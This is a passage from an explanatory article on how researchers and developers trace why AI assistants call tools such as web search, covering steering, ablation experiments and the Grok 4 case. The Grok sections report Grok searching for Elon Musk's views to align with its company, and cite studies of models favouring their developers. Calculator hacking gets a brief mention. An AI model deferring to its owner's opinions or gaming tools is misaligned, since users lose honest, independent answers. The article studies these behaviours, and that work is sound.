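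Subtracting twice this vector reduced every model's call rate to zero. Adding twice the vector raised the rate to 100 per cent in four models and from 7 to 82 per cent in Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B still sent factual questions to the search engine and nearly all arithmetic to the calculator, which suggests that deciding whether to call a tool is partly separate from choosing which tool to call.

The researchers also let the models run real web searches. Qwen3-4B almost never searched when asked about obscure subjects, and answered 29 per cent of the questions correctly. With the vector added, it made about 1.1 searches per question and answered 56 per cent correctly. The model could already search and use the results, so its low search rate reflected a lack of readiness to search.

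However, the decision evidently also depends on activity outside this one direction. When Chen and colleagues set the activity along it to the same value for every question, instead of adding to the existing value, Qwen3-4B's call rate never rose above 16 per cent. In an earlier paper, *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), the same researchers also raised and lowered tool use in five models, but found that running code, searching and asking the user a question had largely different internal patterns.

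### Reading and steering the choice of tool

Wu and colleagues also studied which tool a model chooses when it calls one. For each tool, they averaged the model's activity over two or three example requests. They then predicted the tool for a new request by finding the average closest to the model's activity on that request. To steer the model from a weather tool to a calendar tool, for instance, they would subtract the weather average from the calendar average and add a scaled copy of the difference to the model's activity.

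With 15 tools, steering switched the call to the intended tool in 56 to 78 per cent of the 210 ordered pairs of tools, depending on which of eight models was used. Without steering, the models named that tool in at most 1 per cent of pairs. Many of the failures occurred because steering at the last layer changes only the first token of the tool's name. Four of the tools had names beginning with "get", so the method couldn't turn a request for one of them into a call to another.

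That limit also means steering might just make the tool's name more likely. Wu and colleagues tested this by comparing their direction with one that only raised the name's score. At the last layer, the second direction worked at least as well. In the middle layers of the three models they examined closely, the original direction switched more calls, so it captured part of the choice before the model was ready to write the name.

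Predicting the tool from the model's internal activity is weaker evidence, because a separate text encoder that saw only the user's request could be used to identify the right tool about as well. A successful prediction may therefore show only that the internal activity reflects what the request was about.

### A lean towards calling

Models sometimes call a tool when they should first ask the user for a missing detail. For example, a model may try to play a song on Spotify when the user hasn't named one. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, studied this mistake in six open models. The models made a call in 92 to 99 per cent of cases that needed one, but held back in only 2 to 42 per cent of cases where they should have asked.

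The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for each model. This is a second, smaller network that breaks the model's activity down into features. They picked out features that were more active before calls and others that were more active before questions to the user. Let *m* be the average activity of the first group minus that of the second. They then fitted the equation

*P*(call) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*βm* + *β*₀))).

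Here *β* measures how strongly the balance of features (*m*) affects the decision, and *β*₀ is a constant offset. If the offset were zero, a model with balanced features (*m* = 0) would call half the time. For Qwen3.5-4B, *β* was about 4.0 and *β*₀ about 2.1, which gives a call probability of 0.89 at balance. This model was equally likely to call or ask only when *m* was −*β*₀/*β*, or about −0.53, so the features against calling had to be clearly stronger. Across the six models, the call probability at balance ranged from 0.84 to 0.996.

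To cancel the offset, Shi and colleagues steered each model to shift *m* by −*β*₀/*β*. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions before and after steering.

| Model | Call needed | No call needed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.0 → 91.8 | 37.8 → 51.1 | 69.8 → 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5 → 91.7 | 37.6 → 54.6 | 69.9 → 75.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 98.6 → 89.8 | 2.3 → 9.4 | 55.2 → 53.6 |
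| Gemma-3-4B | 99.2 → 99.2 | 5.6 → 5.6 | 57.1 → 57.0 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 91.7 → 86.7 | 34.7 → 45.9 | 66.0 → 68.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 92.0 → 89.9 | 41.7 → 45.8 | 69.3 → 70.1 |

Four models improved overall, but even the best still called a tool needlessly in nearly half the cases where it should have asked. A written instruction to ask for missing details had a much larger effect on Qwen3.5-4B, raising correct decisions from 38 to 77 per cent when no call was needed but lowering them from 96 to 68 per cent when a call was needed.

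There is better evidence that the lean exists than for how large it is. "Balanced" means that two chosen groups of features have equal average activity, but a unit of activity in one group may not affect the decision as much as a unit in the other. When the researchers varied the autoencoders to check this, 34 of 36 versions still showed a lean towards calling, but the probability of a call at balance for Ministral-3-8B ranged from 0.43 to 0.91. The steering results also don't show that the offset is specifically responsible, since halving the activity of the features that favour calls worked slightly better on that model.

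The finding also concerns tool calls that a model makes instead of asking the user a question, so it doesn't directly explain why an assistant would look up a fact it could state correctly without a search.

### Why the mechanism doesn't reveal the origin

In the scaffold ablation, the habit depends on both the prompt and the weights, because a template works only on a model that has learned to respond to it.

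A researcher can't tell from the tool-call vector which stage of training produced the habit. The vector describes how the finished weights carry out a decision, and agent transcripts in pre-training, fine-tuning examples or reinforcement learning could each have produced that mechanism. For example, the three copies of one model ended with very different call rates after the same reinforcement learning. A researcher might well find a tool-call vector in each copy, but would need the training records to learn that the copies differed only in their fine-tuning examples.

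Comparing a finished model with its base version gives some information about when the lean towards calling tools arose. Shi and colleagues gave the same 3,652 prompts to Qwen3.5-4B and its base version. The base model called a tool on 66 per cent of them and the finished model on 59 per cent. The base model also leaned towards calling, with a probability of 0.96 at balance. Post-training therefore didn't create this lean, and it made calls somewhat rarer. The lean may not come from ordinary web text, however, because developers often add agent transcripts late in pre-training, and Shi and colleagues leave open which stage produced it.

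Wu and colleagues predicted the choice of tool in the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 4B, using each version's tool averages on the other. In the middle layers, these predictions kept 78 to 93 per cent of the accuracy they had with each version's own averages. Post-training may have taught Gemma to act on distinctions that the base model already made, although those could simply be distinctions between topics.

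Repeating the analysis on successive checkpoints would narrow down the timing further. No published study appears to have tracked a tool-call vector across checkpoints. The closest is *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), which measured the probability of the call marker at 15 checkpoints of a model with 600 million parameters and 23 checkpoints of one with a billion. One of its six test prompts told the model not to call a tool. The smaller model called one anyway at all 15 checkpoints, and gave the marker about the same probability as on prompts that needed a call. It therefore showed no sign of learning when not to call a tool over the period tested. But this result rests on a single prompt, and the measurements are of the model's output, so they don't show whether the internal mechanism changed.

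Tracking the mechanism itself across checkpoints is harder, because separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily. Feature 12 at one checkpoint has no particular relation to feature 12 at the next. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes this problem and proposes a method that uses a fixed autoencoder to avoid it. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) instead trains one shared set of features on several pre-training checkpoints to find which features appear, persist or vanish. Researchers could apply either method to tool calls.

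Even a sharp change between two checkpoints can be misleading. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compared four stages of OLMo-2-7B on a task that required recalling information from the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect, raising a probe's accuracy from 79 to 95 per cent, while later stages made little difference. According to the paper, this does not establish which stage formed the underlying pattern. Fine-tuning might have created it, or made an existing pattern easier for the probe to detect.

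## Ablation experiments that separate the causes

Developers can change an assistant's code, its prompt and usually its model, so they can find out which of these a habit depends on without examining the model's internal activity. Suppose a company's assistant keeps searching the web for the birth dates of famous historical figures, as Claude did for Claude Shannon's. The company wants to know whether to change a setting, rewrite the prompt or use another model.

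### Measuring the habit

The company first needs a definition that a program can check. "Searches too much" is too vague, but a script can use the logs to calculate a call rate, such as the share of questions about well-known historical people for which the assistant searches the web at least once. The script should count malformed calls separately, because a change that only breaks the format of a call could otherwise look like a change in the decision to search.

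Every test should use the same requests, taken from real use where possible. Some should need a search, such as questions about today's news. If a new prompt stops the model from searching for news as well as birth dates, the company has found a way to reduce searching in general but may still not know why the model searches for birth dates.

For each run, the company should record the exact model version, the settings and the full text sent to the model, including the order of the tool descriptions. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, reports that including descriptions of all 158 tools markedly reduced a model's tendency to use tools. Shuffling the descriptions also changed performance considerably on tasks where tools gave no benefit. Adding 20 unrelated tools to an assistant might therefore reduce its web searches, even if the search tool itself is unchanged.

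Default settings belong in the record too. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' complaints about worse responses from the company's coding tool to three changes: Anthropic had lowered the default effort setting, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from the conversation, and added a line to the system prompt. The bug made Claude forgetful and led to odd tool choices, and anyone who examined only the prompt and the model would have missed the cause. Each change reached different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find it.

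A company can alternate between the old and new versions throughout the test, instead of testing one this week and the other next week. Any unnoticed background change should then affect both about equally.

### How many requests to use

Random variation can easily hide a moderate effect. To compare call rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a developer needs roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

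independent requests in each condition. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Telling 40 per cent from 50 per cent takes about 385 requests per condition. Telling 40 from 45 takes about 1,530.

Repeated runs of one request aren't independent, because some requests nearly always lead to a search and others almost never do. If half the variation comes from differences between requests, 50 requests run ten times each give about as much information as 91 independent requests, not 500.

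The company can recover much of this loss by using the same requests in both conditions and comparing the results request by request. Suppose the change in measured call rate has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across requests. Detecting an average change of 10 points would take about 71 requests. With ten runs of each request in each condition, that is 1,420 runs, compared with 770 in the unpaired test, but runs are usually easier to get than new, realistic requests.

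This approach doesn't work for very rare habits. Calculator hacking occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.4, so a test of 1,000 ordinary requests would have had only a 30 per cent chance of including at least one case. A developer would do better to start from conversations where the habit occurred and generate the next reply many times under each condition.

### Changing one part at a time

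A sensible first step is to check the code, because changing the prompt will have no effect if a setting forces a search every time. With any such setting turned off, developers can test the system prompt, the tool description and the model version, restoring each before changing the next.

| Change | Result | What the result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop forcing the call | The searches stop | The code caused them | How often the model would search with another prompt |
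| Delete an instruction to check facts | The call rate falls | The instruction contributed | How training made the model respond to it |
| Delete the same instruction | The call rate stays the same | The instruction isn't necessary | Whether another line has the same effect |
| Delete the advice in the tool description | The call rate falls | The advice contributed | Whether it would affect another model |
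| Delete all advice about searching, but keep the tool and the call format | The habit remains | The model has a learned default | Which stage of training produced it, and whether anyone intended it |
| Change only the model version | The call rate changes | The weights contributed | Which differences in training matter |

The third row is easy to misread. If the system prompt tells the assistant to verify dates and the tool description tells it to look up biographical facts, either instruction alone might cause the search. Deleting them one at a time would then change nothing, and the company might wrongly conclude that the habit was learned. Deleting both instructions would reveal their effect.

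Anthropic used this kind of test on a line it had added to Claude Code's prompt, which limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Several weeks of testing before release had found no problem. The company later removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed that the added line had lowered performance by 3 per cent on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. That evaluation measured the quality of the work, not the call rate, but a test of search habits could also miss an effect if it used too few kinds of request.

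Testing many lines creates the opposite risk of false positives. If a developer deletes 20 lines one at a time and none has any real effect, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will appear to matter at the 5 per cent significance level, assuming the tests are independent. The developer should retest any apparent effect on new requests.

xAI, the company that makes Grok, also used ablations in July 2025, after its bot on X posted offensive replies. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted, xAI said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" and identified three lines in the instructions as responsible. One told the bot to reply "just like a human". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the statement also said that an update had unexpectedly brought back old instructions. The prompt influenced the replies, but a software change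 had put those lines in the prompt. A developer who tested only the intended prompt, and not the text the model received, would probably have missed the problem.

### When a deletion removes two things

Deleting one component may remove more than the developer intended. Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions by writing database queries in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*. One of its tools translated a structured request into SQL, a database query language. The prompt forbade the agent from looking up the database's table and column names directly, so it could see them only in the translator's output. Removing the translator therefore also removed the agent's access to those names.

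To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced the translator with a tool that only looked up names. Let *A* be the agent's success rate with the translator, *S* its success rate with the substitute and *C* its success rate with neither. Then

*A* − *C* = (*A* − *S*) + (*S* − *C*).

The first difference on the right measures the effect of the translation, and the second measures the effect of seeing the names. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on a set of 197 tasks, removing the translator lowered success by 6.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the translation itself lowered success by 18.3 points, and seeing the names raised it by 24.9. An ordinary ablation would have made the tool seem barely to matter, because the harm from the translation offset most of the benefit of seeing the names.

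The method works only if the substitute gives the agent the same information as the original tool. Khoeurn and colleagues checked this by counting the column names that appeared in the text the agent saw. They also ran every condition three times and compared the results task by task.

An ablation experiment that measures success can also measure how often a model calls a tool. A search tool's description may explain what the tool does, show how to write a query, and advise the model to check dates. Deleting the whole description removes all three. To test the advice alone, a developer can replace only that part with neutral text of similar length.

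The template for writing a call needs particular care because deleting it removes both the format and any encouragement to search, as in the scaffold ablation on Qwen3-8B. Adding text can cause a similar problem. When Sun and colleagues told the Llama models to reason first, the models made almost no valid calls, which could be mistaken for a decision not to use tools.

### When the prompt and model change together

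New models often arrive with new prompts, as Claude Opus 4.7 did. Suppose a company upgrades from model A to model B and rewrites its prompt at the same time, and the call rate rises from 10 to 90 per cent. To find out why, it runs both prompts on both models. These are invented results:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% |
| Model B | 40% | 90% |

If the company changes the prompt first, the prompt appears to add 20 points and the model 60. If it changes the model first, the model appears to add 30 points and the prompt 50. Both breakdowns add up to the same 80-point rise, so neither is wrong.

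Averaging the two orders gives 35 points for the prompt and 45 for the model. This is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. It is a fair way to share out the total, but it hides the fact that the two changes reinforce each other. The size of that interaction is

90 − 40 − 30 + 10 = 30 points.

The new prompt alone adds 20 points, and the new model alone adds 30. The remaining 30 points appear only when the company makes both changes, and averaging splits them equally between the prompt and the model.

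Part of an interaction can come from the scale of measurement. On model A, the new prompt multiplies the odds of a search by about 3.9. The same increase in odds on model B would raise the call rate from 40 to 72 per cent, producing an interaction of 12 percentage points even though the odds rose by the same factor on both models. Model B's actual rate is 90 per cent, so it responds more strongly to the new prompt as well as searching more under the old one.

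Sun and colleagues asked models to use tools sparingly. On tasks of medium difficulty, this instruction reduced tool use by 0.86 calls per task for Qwen3-4B but only 0.41 for Llama-3.3-70B, so its effect depends on the model. Prompt changes can also interact with each other. Anthropic says its limit on response length hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes", and it now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

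Interactions take more data to detect than simple differences. If all four call rates are near 50 per cent, detecting a 10-point interaction takes about 785 independent requests in each of the four cells, or 3,140 in total. Detecting a simple 10-point difference takes about half as many requests per cell, and only two cells.

### Comparing models on the same requests

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of search rates across models in *To Call or Not to Call* (not the paper by Shi and colleagues whose title begins the same way). They took 500 names of people, places, products and other things from real ChatGPT conversations and asked seven models about each one, "In a paragraph, could you tell me what you know about [name]?"

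Each model answered under three conditions. In the no-tool condition, it could not search. In the always-tool condition, it had to search but wrote its own query. In the self-decision condition, it chose whether to search. Another language model, GPT-4o, split each answer into separate claims and checked them on the web. The answer's score was the share of claims that were correct.

Comparing the first two conditions shows whether a search was worth making. A model *needs* help with a request if its score without the tool falls below a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.9. The *utility* of searching is positive if the score is better with a search than without one, neutral if it is about the same and negative if it is worse. If *s*(tool) and *s*(no tool) are the two scores, the gain from searching has an upper limit:

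*s*(tool) − *s*(no tool) ≤ 1 − *s*(no tool).

A model gains nothing from a search if it already gives a perfect answer. A model that needs help may also gain nothing, because the search may not find anything useful.

Searching can also make an answer worse. When asked about "Sky Blue" without a search tool, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour and scored 1. After a search returned pages about football clubs, it wrote mainly about Coventry City, whose nickname is the Sky Blues, and scored 0.58.

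The researchers also distinguish these measures from the model's perception of them. To measure *perceived need*, they asked the model whether it needed help, without mentioning the tool. They treated its choice in the self-decision condition as its *perceived utility*. Small differences in the wording of the need question could noticeably change the model's answers, so a developer shouldn't rely on such a question to explain why the model searched.

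In the results table, "best choice" is the average score if someone had picked the better of the no-tool and always-tool answers for each request.

| Model | Call rate when free to choose | Score, no tool | Score, always tool | Score, own choice | Score, best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 95% | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
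| Gemma-3-27B | 92% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56% | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30% | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0% | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

A sensible call rate doesn't mean that a model searches on the right requests. GPT-5.5 searched on 32 per cent of requests, close to the 39 per cent under the best choice, yet it scored no higher than when it never searched. The best-choice scores are probably somewhat too high, because choosing the better of two answers after scoring them also benefits from lucky answers and scoring errors. In a separate test of GPT-OSS-120B with Perplexity's search engine, searching would have improved 173 of the 500 answers. The model searched for only 79 of those, and for 65 others where searching didn't improve the answer.

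### What the comparison shows about the weights

All seven models had web search and received the same 500 questions, but the share of questions on which they searched ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. This suggests that the models themselves differ, presumably largely because of training. Mistral's rate of zero is especially informative because searching on every request would have raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83.

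However, the software and text around the models also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. OpenAI's system built the prompt for GPT-5.5. The researchers built their own set-up for Gemma, which wasn't trained to use tools, and ran the other five models with each model's own tool-calling format. They also ran the open models at temperature 0 and GPT-5.5 at temperature 1, because GPT-5.5 doesn't allow 0.

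Results from an earlier version of the paper suggest that the set-up can greatly affect how often a model searches. In that version, the researchers gave all six open models the same written form for deciding whether to search, with an instruction to search only when they needed outside information. Mistral searched on 34 per cent of requests, compared with 0 in the later version, and Llama on 68 per cent, compared with 100. The rates for GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma were the same in both versions. The researchers may have changed other things between versions, but shifts of more than 30 points are a good reason not to treat the rates in the table as fixed properties of the models.

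Chen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in their steering study. They gave all five models the same neutral system prompt, tools and 600 questions, though each model used its own format for calls. Without steering, call rates ranged from 7 per cent for Qwen3-4B to 83 per cent for a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. Those two models probably use almost the same format, so most of the 76-point gap must come from their weights. The models also differ in size, and researchers would need retraining experiments to show which stage of training produced the gap.

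### Hidden text and unrepresentative requests

A prompt can contain text that the developer doesn't see. The text that Wu, Das and colleagues show for GPT-OSS-120B begins by stating that the model is ChatGPT, that its knowledge ends in June 2024 and that the date is 9 March 2026, none of which was written by the user asking about "Sky Blue". Those dates imply that the model's knowledge is almost two years old, which could make it more likely to search. A developer who deleted only the visible instructions would mistake that effect for a learned default.

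With open models, a developer can print the complete text before the model receives it. With a commercial API, the provider may add text that the developer can't see, so deleting the system prompt removes only the developer's part. A consumer app may add more text than the API does. If a habit appears in the app but not in the API, hidden instructions are one possible cause, but the app may also use different settings or a different model.

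The choice of requests can change the result as much as the choice of model. Mistral never searched in the test with 500 names, perhaps because the phrase "what you know about" encouraged it to answer from memory. It searched on 44 per cent of real user questions and 80 per cent of short factual ones. The ranking of models can change too. GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B searched at similar rates in the test with names, 32 and 30 per cent, but at 49 and 100 per cent on the short factual questions.

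A set can also contain realistic requests in unrealistic proportions. Wu, Das and colleagues built their set of real user questions from 250 that had triggered a web search in the original conversations and 250 that hadn't. That balance is useful for studying how a model decides whether to search, but the call rate on such a set isn't an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Suppose a model searches on 80 per cent of the questions that had triggered a search and 10 per cent of those that hadn't. Its call rate on the balanced set is 45 per cent. If only a fifth of a company's real requests are of the kind that had triggered a search, the rate in its product will be 24 per cent.

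### Why a fix doesn't reveal the cause

If a habit stops after a developer changes the prompt, the earlier prompt may not have caused it, because a prompt can also suppress a habit that came from training. In July 2025, for example, xAI changed Grok 4's prompt after the model had searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering some questions. Willison identified the most relevant addition as a line telling Grok that its responses must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. If the searches stopped after that change, that would show that an instruction could suppress them, but not that an earlier instruction had produced them.

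Suppose the company with the birth-date searches measures the following call rates, which are again invented:

| Prompt | Call rate on birth-date questions |
|---|---|
| Search tool and call format only | 60% |
| The company's original prompt | 60% |
| The original prompt, plus "Answer these questions from memory" | 5% |

The new instruction lowers the call rate by 55 points, so it is an effective fix. But the model already had the habit when it was given only the tool and the call format, and the original prompt made no overall difference. The first two rows therefore suggest that the habit is a learned default, and the third shows only that the company can override it.

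Other fixes can mislead in the same way. Further training can make a model call tools less often even if the original habit came from pre-training, and a cap in the code can limit searches that a prompt encouraged. A failed fix is also weak evidence about the cause. If the original prompt tells the assistant to verify every date, adding "avoid unnecessary searches" may do nothing, because the first instruction still makes those searches necessary.

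Undoing a suspected change is usually more informative than adding an instruction against the habit. If birth-date searches began after the company added a line to its prompt, the company can remove that line, keeping everything else the same, and then put it back. If the call rate falls and then rises again over enough requests, the line is a cause of the habit on that model. The company would have to repeat the test to learn whether the line would produce the habit on the next model.

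## Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's views and the limits of outside investigation

Developers can run ablations on their own products, but outsiders who notice an odd habit have far fewer ways to investigate it. In the best-known example, from July 2025, people who asked Grok 4 for its opinion on contested issues found that it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's views.

### What users saw

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. Two days later, Willison (2025), in *Grok*, described asking it "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict" and requesting a one-word answer. On his first attempt, Grok searched the web for "Elon Musk stance on Israel Palestine conflict". It then searched X, Musk's social network, for Musk's own posts containing the words Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

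Grok displays some of its reasoning as it works. Here the reasoning began with statements that Grok has no personal opinions but is "built to seek truth", and that a search might help with a controversial topic. It also included a comment, next to the searches, that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence".

Willison was following up a report by Jeremy Howard, a data scientist. In Howard's run, 54 of the 64 citations were about Musk, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The news site TechCrunch saw the same behaviour on other contested topics, including immigration. But a question about the best type of mango did not lead Grok to look up Musk's views, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

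Grok searched differently in other runs. When another user asked the Israel question, Grok searched X for posts from its own account, found nothing relevant, searched the web for Grok's stance and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you" to "who should one", Grok ran three web searches and two X searches, ignored the one-word limit and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments for each side.

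Grok searched in all these runs on Israel, so measuring how often it searched would not have revealed its habit of looking up Musk's views. The useful measure is how often its queries name Musk, and nobody seems to have published that rate. The posted runs are a poor guide to it, because people are more likely to post runs that surprise them. The contrast between "you" and "one" comes from a handful of runs.

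### Three explanations

A hidden instruction is the simplest explanation, and there was a precedent. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said the company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

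Willison looked for a similar line by asking Grok 4 to repeat its system prompt. The text he got included instructions to answer controversial questions by searching for sources that represent "all parties/stakeholders", and to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Neither this text nor the search tool's instructions, which he requested separately, mentioned Musk. The prompt also allowed Grok to reveal its instructions to anyone who asked, which suggested to Willison that xAI was not trying to hide them.

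The variation between runs is further evidence that Grok was not instructed to consult Musk, since such an instruction probably wouldn't make it search for its own old posts. But an instruction to stay consistent with what Grok and xAI had said in public could explain all of these runs.

Another possibility is that xAI trained Grok to defer to Musk. Tim Kellogg, an AI architect at the software company Icertis, thought the behaviour seemed "baked into the core of Grok", according to The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. Outsiders could not check whether xAI had done so, because it had not published a system card, the document in which companies usually describe how they trained and tested a model.

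Later research shows that xAI's models do favour xAI. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and used other models to score how favourable the responses were. On the study's scale, 0 means a company's models treat it no better than its rivals, and 1 is the greatest possible favouritism. xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. They found no evidence of favouritism in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

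This is only indirect evidence about Grok 4, because the study tested other Grok models and measured the tone of their answers, not their searches. Finke and Casper also say their data cannot show why the favouritism exists. A company might have intended it or caused it by accident, for example by training a model on employees' favourable writing about their employer. The model might also have developed the goal of protecting the company without anyone training it to.

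Willison guessed that Grok's reasoning often turned to Musk's views when someone asked for its opinion because the system prompt identified it as "Grok 4 built by xAI" and it had learned that Musk owns xAI. He thought there was a good chance that xAI had not intended this.

This explanation fits the runs best. "Who do you support" is a question about Grok's own opinion, unlike "who should one support." Looking up Grok's earlier statements is another way to find out what Grok is supposed to think. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a line of visible reasoning that nearly states the inference: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered."

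The inference is only part of an explanation. Learning who owns its developer does not give a model a reason to adopt the owner's opinions. Something in training must have made that step likely, and it could have been anything from news articles about Musk's plans for Grok to examples that xAI wrote for the purpose. Willison's guess could therefore be right even if xAI trained the behavior deliberately.

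### xAI's explanation and its new instructions

On 13 July, The Decoder reported a new developer comment in Grok's system prompt. According to the comment, Grok should not automatically base its preferences on public statements by its developers, particularly Musk. It also stated that this behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

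Two days later, xAI gave an explanation much like Willison's. xAI said that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion. But because it identified itself as xAI's Grok 4, it searched for what xAI or Musk might have said, "to align itself with the company". xAI described a similar problem with the question "What is your surname?" Grok doesn't have one, so it searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler".

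xAI then added the line about "independent analysis". It also added a separate instruction for questions about Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences, which Willison (2025) quoted. For these, Grok was to distrust what other people had written about it and avoid searching. xAI later appended "even when asked", perhaps because the first version had not always worked.

xAI's statement confirms that the searches were real and that the company did not want to defend them. It is weaker evidence that nobody at xAI had intended them, because the company had an obvious interest in saying so. The promise to fix the underlying model suggests that xAI thought at least part of the cause was in the weights.

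xAI did not explain in the statement how it reached its conclusion. It said that it had run ablations to investigate the bot's offensive replies that month, but it mentioned none here, and it may only have read the same kind of visible reasoning that users had posted. The new instructions don't show what caused the searches either, since telling a model not to search can reduce its searches whatever the cause.

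### Tests that would have told more

The most useful missing experiment is to change the line that tells Grok who built it. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) did this with other models in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They gave a model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, along with a list of good and bad words, and asked it to write one of the names beside each word.

In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini in 98 per cent of its choices. Through the API, with no line in the system prompt identifying the model, the figure was 53 per cent, close to chance. Adding one line that identified the model as ChatGPT raised the figure to 94 per cent, while a line identifying the model as Gemini lowered the figure to 0.2 per cent.

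The researchers then tested the names of companies and their chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The table gives the share of choices that favoured the model's real developer or its chief executive.

| Model and comparison | Told its real identity | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, OpenAI over Google | 97.9% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o, Altman over Pichai | 38.0% | 9.0% |
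| GPT-4o, Altman over Amodei | 80.2% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google over OpenAI | 85.2% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Pichai over Altman | 96.3% | 94.9% |

One line about a model's identity can therefore change how it treats a company and, to a lesser extent, the person who runs it. This makes it more plausible that Grok inferred a link to Musk from "built by xAI", although Lehr and colleagues tested word associations, not searches, and did not test Grok. They also found that telling models to be "neutral and unbiased" barely reduced the preference. xAI's line about independent analysis might likewise have stopped the searches without removing a lean towards Musk's views.

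A researcher could have given Grok 4 a set of contested questions under several system prompts: the original, one without the identity line, one that named OpenAI as the developer, and one that named an invented company with an invented owner. If Grok was inferring its opinions from its developer, its queries should have changed with the developer named in the prompt, for example to searches for Altman's views when the prompt named OpenAI. If training had taught it to consult Musk specifically, it should have kept searching for his views. Replacing the identity line would have been more informative than deleting it, because Grok might have learned its own name in training.

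By the formula in the previous section, this would have needed only about 40 independent questions per prompt to detect a fall from 60 to 30 per cent in the share of requests where Grok searched for information about Musk. The researcher would have had to use the API, where users can write the system prompt, and first check that the habit also appeared there.

Even a clear result would not have shown whether xAI had trained Grok to side with its developer. xAI could have investigated by asking earlier checkpoints the same questions. If the queries about Musk had first appeared after a particular round of training, the company would have known which data and rewards to examine. Outsiders had no access to those checkpoints, so they had to rely mainly on Grok's output.

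### Prompts recited by the model

A model recites its system prompt by generating text, as it does with any other answer, so it can omit lines or make them up. Asking again in new conversations is a useful check, because an invented prompt would probably change each time.

In the run that looked for Grok's own posts, the visible reasoning mentioned guidelines that "suggest searching for diverse sources". This matches the line of the system prompt that Willison obtained in a separate conversation, so that line was very probably real. But the match does not show that he had the whole prompt, because if xAI had told Grok to keep one line secret, the model could have produced the same incomplete text every time.

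Published prompts can also be incomplete. When xAI explained the bot's offensive replies, it quoted a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison found that this line was missing from xAI's published prompt history.

Even if outsiders could read Grok's complete prompt, they could not rule out other causes of its behavior. The Decoder described tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that further training or some other control had caused the change.

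Outsiders can at least detect that something has changed. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, asked a model the same questions several times before and after a change to its system prompt. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged the "before" and "after" lists separately, and measured how similar the two averages were. They then shuffled the answers between the two groups many times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles produced averages as different as the real ones, they concluded that the prompt had changed.

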